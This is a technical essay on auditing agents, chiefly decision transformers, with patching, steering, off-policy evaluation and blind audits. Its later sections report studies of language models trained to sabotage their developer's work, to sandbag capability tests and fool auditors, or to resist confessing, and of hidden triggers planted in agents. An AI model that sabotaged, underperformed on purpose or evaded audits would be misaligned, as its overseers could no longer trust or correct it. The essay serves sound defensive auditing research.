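Experiments by the research group EleutherAI are closer to the DT-Circuits check. They used "quirky" language models, trained to answer by one rule when the prompt names Alice and by another when it names Bob. Each detector learned from Alice's examples and was meant to flag Bob's. Some detectors used attribution patching, a fast, gradient-based approximation to activation patching. According to EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of these consistently did better than detectors that used only activations.

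The results also varied between tasks and models. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports an AUROC above 0.999 on some datasets when the detector could use statistics from the whole test set, and lower scores when it could not. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, detection on non-arithmetic tasks was much worse for Llama 3.1 8B than for Mistral 7B, although Llama still showed the planted behaviour. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) found no detector that was effective across all models and tasks.

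Keenan and colleagues achieved a perfect AUROC on quirky arithmetic models, but their test problems were no harder than the training problems. EleutherAI had found that greater difficulty alone could shift a model's activations, which would make harmless inputs look anomalous. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about false alarms in unfamiliar situations.

The threshold is especially hard to set for agents because they act many times per episode. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting it so that, for example, 5% of trusted inputs raise a false alarm. If an agent acts 100 times per episode and the errors are independent, $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%, of normal episodes would contain at least one false alarm. To reduce this to 5%, the auditor would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per action, which would take thousands of trusted actions to estimate. Scoring whole episodes may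 work better, since EleutherAI found that judging inputs in batches was more accurate than judging them one at a time.

A validation experiment should include normal episodes, episodes with a planted trigger, and harmless episodes with unusual layouts or requested returns. The researcher should compare the check with a simple detector that measures only how unusual the observation is. If the simple detector does just as well, attribution adds nothing. The comparison could use EleutherAI's *cupbearer*, a software library with a common interface for anomaly detectors and test tasks.

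### Reducing steering when it becomes dangerous

Steering can push an agent into a hazard as well as away from one. DT-Circuits reduces the steering strength $\alpha$ if the vector pushes the action probabilities towards illegal or dangerous actions. This check needs the current observation, the steered action probabilities and a rule for which actions are forbidden. In Dynamic Obstacles, the rule could forbid "forward" when a wall or ball is directly ahead. An auditor can use the reductions in $\alpha$ to find where the vector favours a forbidden action.

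The method assumes that weaker steering is safer. Suppose the unsteered agent has a 0.6 probability of walking into a ball and steering lowers it to 0.3. A program that reduces the steering strength $\alpha$ whenever this probability exceeds 0.1 would push the probability back towards 0.6. Comparing the steered probability with the unsteered one would avoid this mistake, but the agent would still have a 0.3 probability of colliding.

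The check shares its short name, Directer, with a method for language models by Kang and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. Their method has no list of forbidden outputs. It makes the model pay more attention to the user's instruction, and accepts the steered model's preferred next token $\tilde{y}$ only if the unsteered model also finds it plausible:

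$$p(\tilde{y}) \ge \beta\, p(y^*)$$

Here $p$ is the unsteered model's probability, $y^*$ is its preferred token and $\beta$ is 0.5. If the token fails the test, the program halves the number of steered layers and tries again. If no setting passes, it uses the unsteered output.

On Llama 3.1 8B, Kang and Kim's method raised average accuracy across three sets of instruction-following tests from 70.0% to 76.5%. The best competing steering method reached 72.1% after tuning. On maths problems with a required answer format, another tuned method cut the share of correct answers from 82.7% to 62.7%, while Kang and Kim's raised it to 86.9%. Their method also made text generation about 16% slower. This is good evidence that feedback can limit the damage from excessive steering, but Kang and Kim did not measure how often their method prevents a dangerous output.

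Their plausibility rule would be a poor safeguard for an agent. If the unsteered agent has a 0.90 probability of moving into a ball and a 0.06 probability of turning right, the rule rejects a steered right turn because 0.06 is less than half of 0.90. The more strongly the agent favours the collision, the less likely the rule is to let steering prevent it. A list of forbidden actions, as in DT-Circuits, suits this case better.

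DT-Circuits reduces strength by lowering $\alpha$ in small steps, whereas Kang and Kim remove layers. They do this because changing their scaling factor gave little fine control, with accuracy stable for values from 10 to 100,000. That result may not carry over to DT-Circuits, because they multiplied the vectors that attention heads use to find the instruction, while DT-Circuits adds a steering vector. In some of Bloom and Bailey's MemoryDT tests, the effect of moving along a direction grew gradually. An auditor should check each vector for this gradual change, because small steps are of little use if the effect switches on suddenly.

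Another approach is to design steering that does not affect ordinary inputs. In *AlphaSteer* (2025), the activations for harmless prompts stayed in place as the steering strength increased, while those for malicious prompts moved towards refusal. But Mistral 7B's exam accuracy fell sharply under AlphaSteer in the PatchBench tests, so the method may not protect every kind of ordinary input.

The DT-Circuits check is most likely to raise a false alarm when its rule is too strict. If steering raises the probability of a forbidden action from 0.001 to 0.01, the program may weaken a useful vector for little benefit. The check is most likely to miss harm that develops over several permitted moves, such as when an agent walks into a corner that moving balls then close off. Small probabilities also accumulate, so an agent with a 2% chance of a forbidden action at each step has a 64% chance of taking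 at least one in 50 steps.

A researcher could validate the method by running full episodes from the same starting positions without steering, with fixed steering and with feedback-limited steering, and counting collisions, timeouts and arrivals at the goal. Some of these should be positions from which the unsteered agent usually collides, to test the assumption that weaker steering is safer. The experiment also needs a version that only removes forbidden actions from the agent's choices. The program already has a list of these actions, so adjusting $\alpha$ is worthwhile only if the agent then reaches the goal more often or avoids hazards that the list does not cover.

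## What recorded data cannot show about a patched or steered agent

Most of the tests proposed so far need a simulator in which the agent can act, fail and start again. Developers who chose offline training because trial and error was dangerous may not have one, in which case the auditor has only the model and the recorded data. The auditor can still patch or steer the model on recorded inputs and measure how its next action changes, but it is much harder to establish what would happen after that action.

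### Where the recordings run out

A dataset covers a situation if it contains enough examples of that situation, and of the possible actions in it, to learn from. Steering tends to move an agent into situations the dataset does not cover. Suppose the behaviour policy always passed obstacles on the right, and a steering vector makes the agent pass on the left. The auditor can confirm on a recorded observation that the vector makes the agent favour "left". Once the agent has moved left, it receives an observation unlike any in the recordings, and nothing in training determined what it should do next. The auditor has no reference activations for that situation either, because the averages used for ablation, the clean runs used for patching and the contrasting sets used to build the vector all come from recorded situations.

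Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient*, consider a single situation in which an action $a$ earns a reward of $1 - a^2$. The best action is 0, but the recordings contain only actions more than 0.5 away from it. A decision transformer could not find the better actions in the gap, whereas a critic (a learned value function) could guide the agent to them because the reward changes smoothly. But if actions within 0.1 of zero caused a crash, the recordings would be the same, and the critic would still recommend zero.

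Small departures also compound. Suppose a steered agent has a 1% chance per step of leaving the covered situations and never returns. Over $H$ steps, with $\epsilon$ for the chance per step, the expected number of steps outside coverage is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right] \approx \frac{\epsilon H^2}{2} \quad \text{when } \epsilon H \text{ is small}$$

This gives about 2 steps in a 20-step episode and about 37 in a 100-step episode. The calculation is too pessimistic for an agent that can recover from mistakes. MemoryDT's recordings included some recoveries, whereas a model trained only on smooth expert runs has no such examples to imitate.

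In a simulator, the auditor can let the steered agent continue, save its activations in the new situations and use them to recompute the averages and steering vectors. A limited live trial allows less, but the auditor can still measure how often the agent reaches situations the recorded data doesn't cover in the first few steps, while a supervisor stands ready to take over.

### One action and a whole episode

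In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied VPT, a 250-million-parameter Minecraft agent trained first to imitate videos of human play and then by reinforcement learning. They replayed a recorded 15-second episode to the network and set each of its 8,192 attention outputs to zero in turn, frame by frame. This is an open-loop test, because the agent's output does not affect what it sees next, as it would in a closed-loop test such as a rollout.

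The ablations changed the probability of attacking when the agent was already uncertain, but had almost no effect when that probability was near 0% or 100%. The pattern was nearly identical in log probabilities. The frames an auditor selects can therefore determine how important a component appears.

Effects on single actions did not reliably predict what happened over an episode. Jucys and colleagues cite earlier work in which ablating one attention head clearly changed the logit difference between attacking and not attacking, yet the agent completed its task as well as before. The agent they studied sometimes mistook a villager standing under leaves for a tree, and killed the villager in roughly 30% of episodes set up this way. To prevent this, they tried blocking every attack unless the agent was at least 99% certain. In this preliminary experiment, the agent left the villager alone but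 later got stuck trying to dig and could not finish its task, which replaying the villager scene would not have revealed.

Even with a simulator, not every such test is practical. One VPT rollout takes about 15 minutes of processor time, and Jucys and colleagues estimate that each ablation would need hundreds or even thousands of rollouts. A thousand would take about 250 hours. A sensible compromise is to use replays to choose a few interventions and run rollouts only for those.

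### Estimating harm from recordings

Without rollouts, the auditor has to estimate the steered agent's average cost from episodes in which someone else chose the actions. This is off-policy evaluation. Its standard method, importance sampling, gives more weight to recordings that the steered agent would have been more likely to produce:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid h_t)}, \qquad \hat{J} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, C_i$$

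Here $\pi_e$ is the steered policy, $\pi_b$ the behaviour policy, $h_t$ the information available before action $a_t$, and $C_i$ the total cost of recording $i$. To get $\pi_e$ for a decision transformer, the auditor feeds in the recorded observations and actions, updates the requested return from the recorded rewards, turns on the steering vector and reads off the probability of the recorded action.

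Suppose the behaviour policy chose each of two actions with a probability of 0.5, and the steered agent chooses the first with a probability of 0.75. The ratio of the steered agent's probability to the behaviour policy's is 1.5 for the first action and 0.5 for the second. A 20-step recording that contains only the first action has a weight of $1.5^{20}$, or about 3,325. If it were one of 1,000 recordings and had a cost of 1, it would add 3.3 to the estimated average cost, even if no episode could have a cost above 1.

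Such a recording is very rare, but the 2% of recordings in which the agent takes the first action at least 15 times carry, on average, about 62% of the total weight. A thousand recordings therefore provide about as much information as 12 episodes of the steered agent. If steering raised the probability of the first action only to 0.55, they would provide as much as about 820 episodes. Importance sampling is therefore most useful for small changes and short episodes.

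*Low Variance Off-policy Evaluation with State-based Importance Sampling* (2022) describes the error as growing exponentially with episode length. Two common variants can reduce it. Per-decision importance sampling weights each step's cost only by the ratios up to that step, and weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. However, *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that, in the worst case, the number of recordings both methods need still grows like $2^H$, which is about a million for 20 steps. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) gives conditions under which the per-decision method reduces the variance, but shows that it doesn't always.

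Decision transformers add two difficulties. First, the auditor may have to estimate $\pi_b$, because the recordings may come from several unknown policies. If each estimated probability is 5% too low, a recording's weight is 2.8 times too large after 20 steps. Second, if the agent always takes its most probable action, any recording that differs from its choices at even one step gets a weight of zero. For continuous actions, *Online Decision Transformer* (2022) describes the original model as a deterministic policy, so almost no recorded action would match its output exactly.

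### Learned models, critics and bounds

The auditor could instead train a model of the environment and run the steered agent in it. Bai and colleagues mention the Trajectory Transformer as a candidate, which learns to predict observations, actions and rewards together. The results are reliable only if the model is accurate in the situations the steered agent reaches, which are the situations with the least data. The model's errors can also compound from one predicted step to the next.

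A critic avoids generating whole episodes. To estimate the future cost $Q_C$ of the steered agent, the auditor would repeatedly fit

$$Q_C(s,a) \leftarrow c + Q_C(s',a'), \qquad a' \sim \text{steered policy}$$

where $c$ is the immediate cost and $s'$ the next observation. The estimate for one step includes the estimate for the next, so an error about an unfamiliar action $a'$ spreads backwards. Lin and colleagues found this risk serious enough to train their critic only on recorded actions. That makes the critic more stable, but it then no longer estimates the cost of the steered agent. Critics also have to fill gaps in the data, which is especially risky when a small change in action separates a near miss from a collision.

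A bound makes weaker assumptions, but may be too loose to use. In the example with a 1% chance of leaving coverage at each step, suppose the cost of a step is at most 1. The unknown part of the average total cost is then at most about 2 over 20 steps and about 37 over 100 steps. The bound still requires good estimates of the costs inside coverage and of the chance of leaving it.

A good simulator makes all of this unnecessary, since the auditor can measure the cost directly. A live trial can give at least a rough upper limit on the rate of harm. If 100 independent supervised episodes contain no harm, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful episodes is about 3%. The auditor can also record the exact probability of every action taken during the trial, so later importance sampling would not require an estimate of $\pi_b$.

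### Copying past actions

Recordings can also make a bad policy look better than a good one. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking in the recordings from the light, although the light is an effect of braking. On the road, it brakes only when the light is already on. De Haan and colleagues call this failure to identify what caused the expert's actions "causal misidentification", and later work usually calls it causal confusion.

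In their experiments with Pong, showing the network its previous action reduced its error on held-out recordings but also reduced its score when it played. They also reproduce results from an earlier study of simulated driving, in which one policy received the car's past positions and another did not:

| Input | Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
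|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the recordings better but drove worse, so an auditor who had only recordings would have preferred the wrong policy. The difference in distance is clearer evidence of the worse driving than the collision counts, which varied widely.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common form of this problem, in which an imitator repeats its previous action. If a recorded driver waits at a red light and then drives off, a policy that always copies the driver's last action is wrong only once, when the light changes, but the same policy would never move if it were driving the car. Wen and colleagues trained a small network to predict an agent's next action from its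 previous nine. On all six simulated-robot tasks, the imitators' actions were easier to predict than the experts'. On one task, the mean squared error was 0.00107 for the imitator and 0.0086 for the expert. Imitators with more predictable actions also tended to earn less reward.

A model can be expected to copy its past actions when consecutive actions are strongly correlated and it can easily recover the past ones. A decision transformer always meets the second condition because its input tokens include past actions.

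Some decision transformers may not copy their past actions. History can be essential to performance, and Chen and colleagues' Pong score collapsed when the context was only one step long. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found copying in policies trained by regression. In diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, it found that the link between past and current actions was roughly 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations. Neither copying study tested decision transformers, and both measured copying in rollouts, so an auditor with only recordings can't repeat their test.

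Torne and colleagues improved the diffusion policies by also training them to predict past actions. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) later found that another part of their procedure, freezing the network that processes images, also contributed to success. An improvement after retraining is therefore weak evidence about what was wrong with the original policy.

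### Separating copying from a response to the hazard

Attention patterns may suggest which inputs to examine. Wang and colleagues argue that attention should concentrate on recent timesteps in two simulated-robot tasks where the latest observation contains everything needed to choose an action. But a model may attend to an old action without using it, and patching can test whether the model uses it.

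Suppose a vehicle can brake or accelerate, and the metric is the logit for "brake" minus the logit for "accelerate". The table gives invented values for two models:

| Past actions | Latest observation | Model that responds to the hazard | Model that copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Clear road | −4 | −4 |
| Accelerate | Hazard | +3 | −3 |
| Brake | Clear road | −3 | +3 |
| Brake | Hazard | +4 | +4 |

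Most recorded moments look like the first or last row, where the two models behave identically. The models differ only when the situation has just changed. Those moments are rare in the data but especially important for safety.

The auditor takes the last row as the clean run and the first as the corrupt run, with the same returns-to-go in both. Patching only the latest observation token raises the responsive model's logit difference from −4 to +3, which restores 0.875 of the difference between the two runs. Patching only the past-action tokens raises it to −3, which restores 0.125. For the copying model, the two scores are swapped.

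The patches should replace the tokens' starting vectors, because after the first layer attention heads may already have moved information from earlier actions into an observation token. The auditor should also patch earlier observations separately, because a model can infer its past actions from how the view has changed. A mixed run may be off-distribution, for example when the action tokens indicate braking but the observations show the vehicle speeding up. The safest pairs come from recorded moments when a hazard has just appeared or disappeared.

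Even a clear result doesn't show how often copying causes a collision. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (Zhou, Shi and Li, 2025) presents a closed-loop driving benchmark that keeps the first second of history fixed but assigns different destinations, so that continuing as before is often wrong. An auditor could similarly make a hazard appear in a simulator after a long run of "accelerate" actions.

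*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that sets a system's starting state to identify inputs that a policy should ignore, without further help from the expert. A supervised live trial could likewise start the agent at different distances from a soft obstacle. The agent has no past actions to copy at the first step, so comparing these starts with later encounters would show whether the history weakens its response.

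### Causes in the model and causes in the world

Patching can show that an input or activation affects the model's action. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) represents an imitation policy as a graph, with arrows from the observations it uses to the action it takes. An auditor can test such arrows by patching. Whether the action then prevents harm depends on causal links in the environment, which patching does not test.

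The recordings can mislead about these effects if the behaviour policy used information they omit. In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients are frail, but the records don't say which. Doctors recognise frailty and give a drug to all the frail patients and nobody else. Of the frail patients, 20% die with the drug and 30% would die without it. Of the other patients, 5% die without it.

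In the records, 20% of treated patients and 5% of untreated patients die, so the drug appears harmful. An auditor might find a direction that controls whether the model chooses the drug and steer the model away from choosing it. Importance sampling would predict a death rate of 5% for the steered model, but the true rate would be 17.5%, compared with 12.5% under the doctors. The patching result could be correct about the model and still lead to a harmful fix.

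There is a further problem for models that read their own past actions. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A sequence model trained on these recordings, without the expert's knowledge, chooses a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every recorded choice was correct:

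$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The *do* means that someone sets the action without using the expert's information. Ortega and colleagues call it a self-delusion when a model mistakenly treats its own action as evidence about the world. They extend the argument to return conditioning, where the requested return can also act as false evidence.

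Steering can affect a model's actions even after the auditor turns it off. If a vector makes a hospital model withhold a drug, "no drug" becomes a token in the model's context. In the recorded data, doctors withheld the drug only from patients they judged not to be frail, so the model's later actions may suit a healthier patient. An auditor could detect this influence by patching only the past-action token and measuring the next action, but this would not show whether the patient is frail.

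The problem largely disappears when the observations contain all the information available to the behaviour policy, as in MemoryDT's task, where the instruction is visible at the start. In the hospital case, a simulator helps only if it represents frailty and its effects correctly, and one fitted to the same records would repeat the error. A small randomised trial is better evidence because it assigns the drug at random, regardless of what doctors know that the records omit. It would need ethical approval and a rule for stopping early, and it may be impossible where withholding treatment is already known to be dangerous.

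### Patching metrics for continuous actions

The examples so far have mostly used separate actions such as "brake" and "accelerate". For continuous actions, which call for a squared-error loss, the model of Chen and colleagues outputs a single vector, so there are no logits to subtract. The closest replacement measures how far a patch moves the action from its corrupt value towards its clean one:

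$$\text{restored action} = \frac{(a_{\text{patched}}-a_{\text{corrupt}})\cdot(a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupt}})}{\lVert a_{\text{clean}}-a_{\text{corrupt}}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose an action consists of steering and braking. The corrupt action is (0, 0), the clean action is (0, 0.8), and the patch produces (0.6, 0.4). A score that measures movement from the corrupt action toward the clean one is 0.5, because the patch restored half of the braking. The score does not reflect the sharp turn, so the auditor should also report the part of the change that lies off the line between the two actions. The units also matter, since a change of 0.1 may be trivial for one robot joint and dangerous for another.

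Some later models, including the one by Bai and colleagues, output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each part of the action. The auditor can then compare the log probability densities of two reference actions, $a_1$ and $a_2$:

$$\log p(a_1)-\log p(a_2) = \frac{(a_1-a_2)\left(\mu-\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\right)}{\sigma^2}$$

The difference in log-density between two reference actions resembles a logit difference, but it depends on both the mean action and the spread around it. With reference braking levels of 0.8 and 0 and a mean of 0.6, the difference is 4 when $\sigma$ is 0.2 and 16 when $\sigma$ is 0.1. A patch that halves $\sigma$ could therefore quadruple the score without changing the average braking. Reporting $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately avoids this confusion.

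Neither metric measures danger. If the clean action swerves left around an obstacle and the corrupt action swerves right, a patch that closes half the gap may send the vehicle straight into it. Squared-error loss can cause the same problem without any patch. If half the recorded drivers swerved left and half swerved right in situations the model can't distinguish, the prediction that minimises the loss is the average, which is to drive straight ahead.

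In a simulator, the auditor can apply the clean, corrupt and patched actions from the same state and measure the smallest distance to the obstacle in each case. A soft barrier and a low speed limit would allow a similar comparison on a test track, but the results might not hold at full speed.

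## Which safety claims the experiments support

When an auditor reports having found the cause of an agent's collisions, this could mean any of four things, and each needs stronger evidence than the one before:

- Local effect: this component affects this action on these inputs. The auditor needs an ablation or a patch on those inputs, and the same intervention on other components for comparison.
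- Control: this direction controls the behaviour across new inputs. The auditor needs inputs that played no part in finding the direction, and random directions as a control.
- Repair: this intervention removes the behaviour over whole episodes without serious side effects. The auditor needs rollouts that include the situations that used to cause the behaviour, and a list of behaviours that should stay the same.
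- Absence: the agent has no unwanted behaviour of this kind. The auditor needs evidence that the search covered every relevant situation, or that it would almost certainly have found the behaviour.

| Experiment | Strongest claim supported | What is missing for a stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's ablations of the one-layer agent | Local effect | Collision counts over many layouts and ball colours |
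| Bloom's patching of MemoryDT | Local effect | More layouts, and patches in both directions |
| Jucys and colleagues' ablations of a Minecraft agent | Local effect | Rollouts of the ablated agent |
| Mini and colleagues' cheese vector | Local effect | Transfer to mazes with cheese elsewhere, which failed |
| Mini and colleagues' single-activation edit | Control, in mazes not used for tuning | Success rates over whole episodes, and side effects |
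| Bloom and Bailey's instruction direction | Control, at one decision | Random directions, and rollouts to the end of the episode |
| Häon and colleagues' robot steering | Control, for some kinds of movement | Task completion rates |
| Poupart and colleagues' route steering | Control, over whole episodes in one gridworld | Reliability, since the agent still took the wrong route in nearly a fifth of episodes |
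| Liu and colleagues' cost limit | Close to repair, for average cost on five tasks | The share of episodes over the limit, and success on harder tasks |

None of these experiments supports a claim of absence. The experiment that came closest to repair changed the model's training and inputs rather than editing its activations. The evidence for control varies in quality. Poupart and colleagues tested their vectors over full episodes and compared them with random vectors. Bloom and Bailey did neither, but they correctly predicted much of the effect of inputs the model had never received.

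### Observation, intervention and counterfactual evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about a network's internals by the kind of causal evidence behind them, using Judea Pearl's three levels. Observation shows that two things occur together. Intervention shows the average effect of changing one of them. Counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened in a single case if one thing had been different. Evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher level.

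Suppose an auditor of the one-layer Dynamic Obstacles agent notices that head 1's output changes whenever a ball is ahead. This is an observation, and it could hold even if the head had no effect on the action. Replacing the head's output with its average and measuring the probability of "forward" is an intervention. After an accident, the auditor might ask a counterfactual question, such as whether the agent would have avoided the ball in that episode if a certain vector had been switched on at step 12.

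In a simulator, the auditor can restore the saved state at step 12, add the vector and run the rest of the episode with the same random numbers. The comparison is valid only if moving the agent doesn't change how the simulator uses those numbers. Otherwise, the balls may move differently for an unrelated reason. Nobody can rerun a real accident on a road or in a hospital. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, because the answer depends on what is held fixed. They also leave open when activation patching in a transformer counts as counterfactual evidence.

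A higher level of evidence does not make a claim broader. A rerun might show that steering would have prevented one collision, but not what effect it would have in the next room. An average over 500 rooms is only interventional evidence, a lower level, but it is much more useful for deciding whether to deploy the steering vector. An audit report should therefore give both the level of evidence and the range of inputs tested.

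In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, and part of the gap may come from how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates". One common overstatement is to call a patching result "the circuit" for a behaviour when other components might be able to do the same job. For Bloom's agent, the evidence supports the claim that replacing head 1's output with its average made the agent likely to move into a ball in the situation tested. It does not show that head 1 is the obstacle-avoidance mechanism.

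Joshi and colleagues discuss a pragmatic approach proposed by Nanda and colleagues, in which an auditor doesn't need to know what a component represents and instead judges a method by its results on a test task chosen to stand in for the real goal. This is reasonable for a steering vector if deployment closely resembles the test. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test but fail elsewhere. The cheese vector, for example, worked in the maze used to build it but not in mazes where the cheese was somewhere else.

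### From a local effect to a repair

An auditor who has shown a local effect must also show that the direction itself matters before claiming control. *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection* describes experiments in which researchers steered a language model while it made policy decisions in invented scenarios. Vectors for irrelevant themes flipped its decisions at least as often as vectors for relevant ethical concepts. With only the ethical vectors, the researchers might have concluded that the decisions depended specifically on those concepts.

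Auditors should also state the range of new inputs a claim covers. MemoryDT's task has only four combinations of instruction and layout, and Bloom and Bailey tested each at two requested returns, for eight scenarios in total. Reliable control in all eight would cover every case of that decision at those returns, but it would not show that the direction works in a longer corridor or with a third kind of object.

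A direction can control an agent's behaviour well and still repair it poorly. For example, a vector that lowers an agent's chance of colliding from 2% to 0.5% per step would still leave collisions in 22% of 50-step episodes. The agent may also avoid the original failure and then fail in a new way, like the Minecraft agent that stopped attacking the villager but later got stuck while digging.

Before seeing the results, the auditor should decide what counts as a serious side effect, such as a drop of more than two percentage points in how often the agent reaches the goal. Otherwise, the auditor can choose a limit that the vector happens to meet.

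### Why a failed search does not show absence

Suppose the repaired agent completes 300 independent episodes without a collision. If its true collision rate per episode is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The auditor can therefore report with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. For $n$ episodes without a failure, the bound is roughly $3/n$, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 such episodes.

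This bound holds only for episodes drawn the same way as the 300 test episodes. Suppose the agent always hits red balls, and a red ball appears in one test episode in 10,000. The collision rate under test conditions is then 0.01%, and there is a 97% chance that none of the 300 episodes will reveal the problem. In a building full of red balls, the agent could collide in every episode.

The auditor can extend the bound to deployment by assuming that no kind of episode is more than $k$ times as common there as in testing. The failure rate in deployment is then at most $k$ times the original bound, or about 5% if $k$ is 5. If deployment includes a situation that testing could never have produced, no value of $k$ makes the assumption true.

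The episodes must also be independent. If MemoryDT always takes its most probable action, it can produce only four different episodes at a given requested return, however often the auditor runs it. The small corridor model that met its request in all 300 episodes had only three starting positions. If nothing else varied and its choices were deterministic, the 300 episodes included at most three different ones.

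An auditor can do better than random episodes by searching for situations likely to cause trouble. How reassuring it is to find nothing then depends on how good the search is. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the agent has a fault, and $s$ the chance that the search would find it. If the search never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}$$

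*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated investigator could identify the planted behaviour in 56 language models, each with one of 14 such behaviours. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. One of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. If an agent starts with a 50% chance of having a fault, and a search would find that fault 58.0% of the time, a failed search lowers the chance only to about 30%. For the hardest group of models to audit, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. At that rate, a failed search would lower the chance to about 44%.

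None of the decision transformer experiments in the table provides a value for $s$. Good ordinary performance is also little reassurance, because Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *TrojanTO* that they planted hidden, triggered behaviour in decision transformers with little loss of ordinary performance.

### Blind audits of planted behaviour

Researchers can use a blind audit to measure how well a search works. They plant a behaviour in some models but not others, then give all the models to auditors who don't know which is which.

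In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) used this design to test the checks Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had internal company knowledge, and trained three copies to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They trained two copies on examples of subtle sabotage, and one of these also on invented documents describing the behaviour. They trained the third on examples of blatant sabotage. The two benign models were the starting model and a copy trained on documents based on Anthropic's written principles for Claude.

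An automated agent first tested the models, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 instructions. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the three sabotaging models and below 50% for the two benign ones. Random guessing would classify all five correctly one time in 32, or one time in 10 if the auditor knew that three were sabotaging.

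Working alone, the automated agent identified only the blatant saboteur. It usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two but left them out of its overall summary, and the average scores didn't separate these models from the benign ones. The human auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. An auditor of a decision transformer should also examine the worst rollouts individually.

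This result applies to saboteurs that were fairly easy to catch. They also sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic, and Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide their behaviour.

Auditors did much worse in a test with models designed to fool them. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used two models that deliberately underperformed on capability tests and three benign ones. Two of the benign models had odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, which were meant to cause false alarms. The auditors spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and looking for signs of deception in the activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, flagging all three benign models and clearing one of the underperformers.

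In a second phase, the auditors had up to 80 more person-hours and could retrain the models. They caught the underperformer they had missed and cleared one benign model, but they were no longer confident about the other underperformer, so their score rose only to two out of five. Training on one correct answer restored full performance in both underperformers, but it sometimes improved benign models too. Taylor and colleagues say their test included too few models to estimate a detection rate.

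Access to a model's internals doesn't always help auditors. On the AuditBench models that were easiest to audit, tools that use internal activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steering often produced false confessions. AuditBench has no clean models, so it can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to report a fault in one.

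### A blind audit for decision transformers

A similar test for decision transformers could use 60 small agents, 30 with a planted fault and 30 without, trained by people who take no part in the audit. The faults should have different triggers, such as an object in view, an event several steps earlier, a narrow range of requested returns, or a combination. The same objects should appear as often in the clean agents' recordings as in the faulty agents' recordings, and some clean agents should have harmless habits, such as always going round the room clockwise.

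Planted and clean agents should also perform equally well in ordinary episodes. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a US intelligence research programme that tested detectors for hidden triggers. Its organisers built 19,264 models, about half with triggers, including several sets of reinforcement learning agents. False alarms were a major problem throughout, because a badly trained model can make consistent mistakes that look like the effect of a trigger. The organisers therefore tried to make all the models as accurate as possible. For decision transformers, the researchers should compare planted and clean agents at several requested returns, so that auditors can't identify the planted ones by their poor performance.

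The clean agents may still have faults. The programme found that models can develop on their own weaknesses that resemble planted triggers, by learning misleading shortcuts from their data. If an auditor demonstrates a real fault that nobody planted, the referee should record it separately rather than count it as a false alarm.

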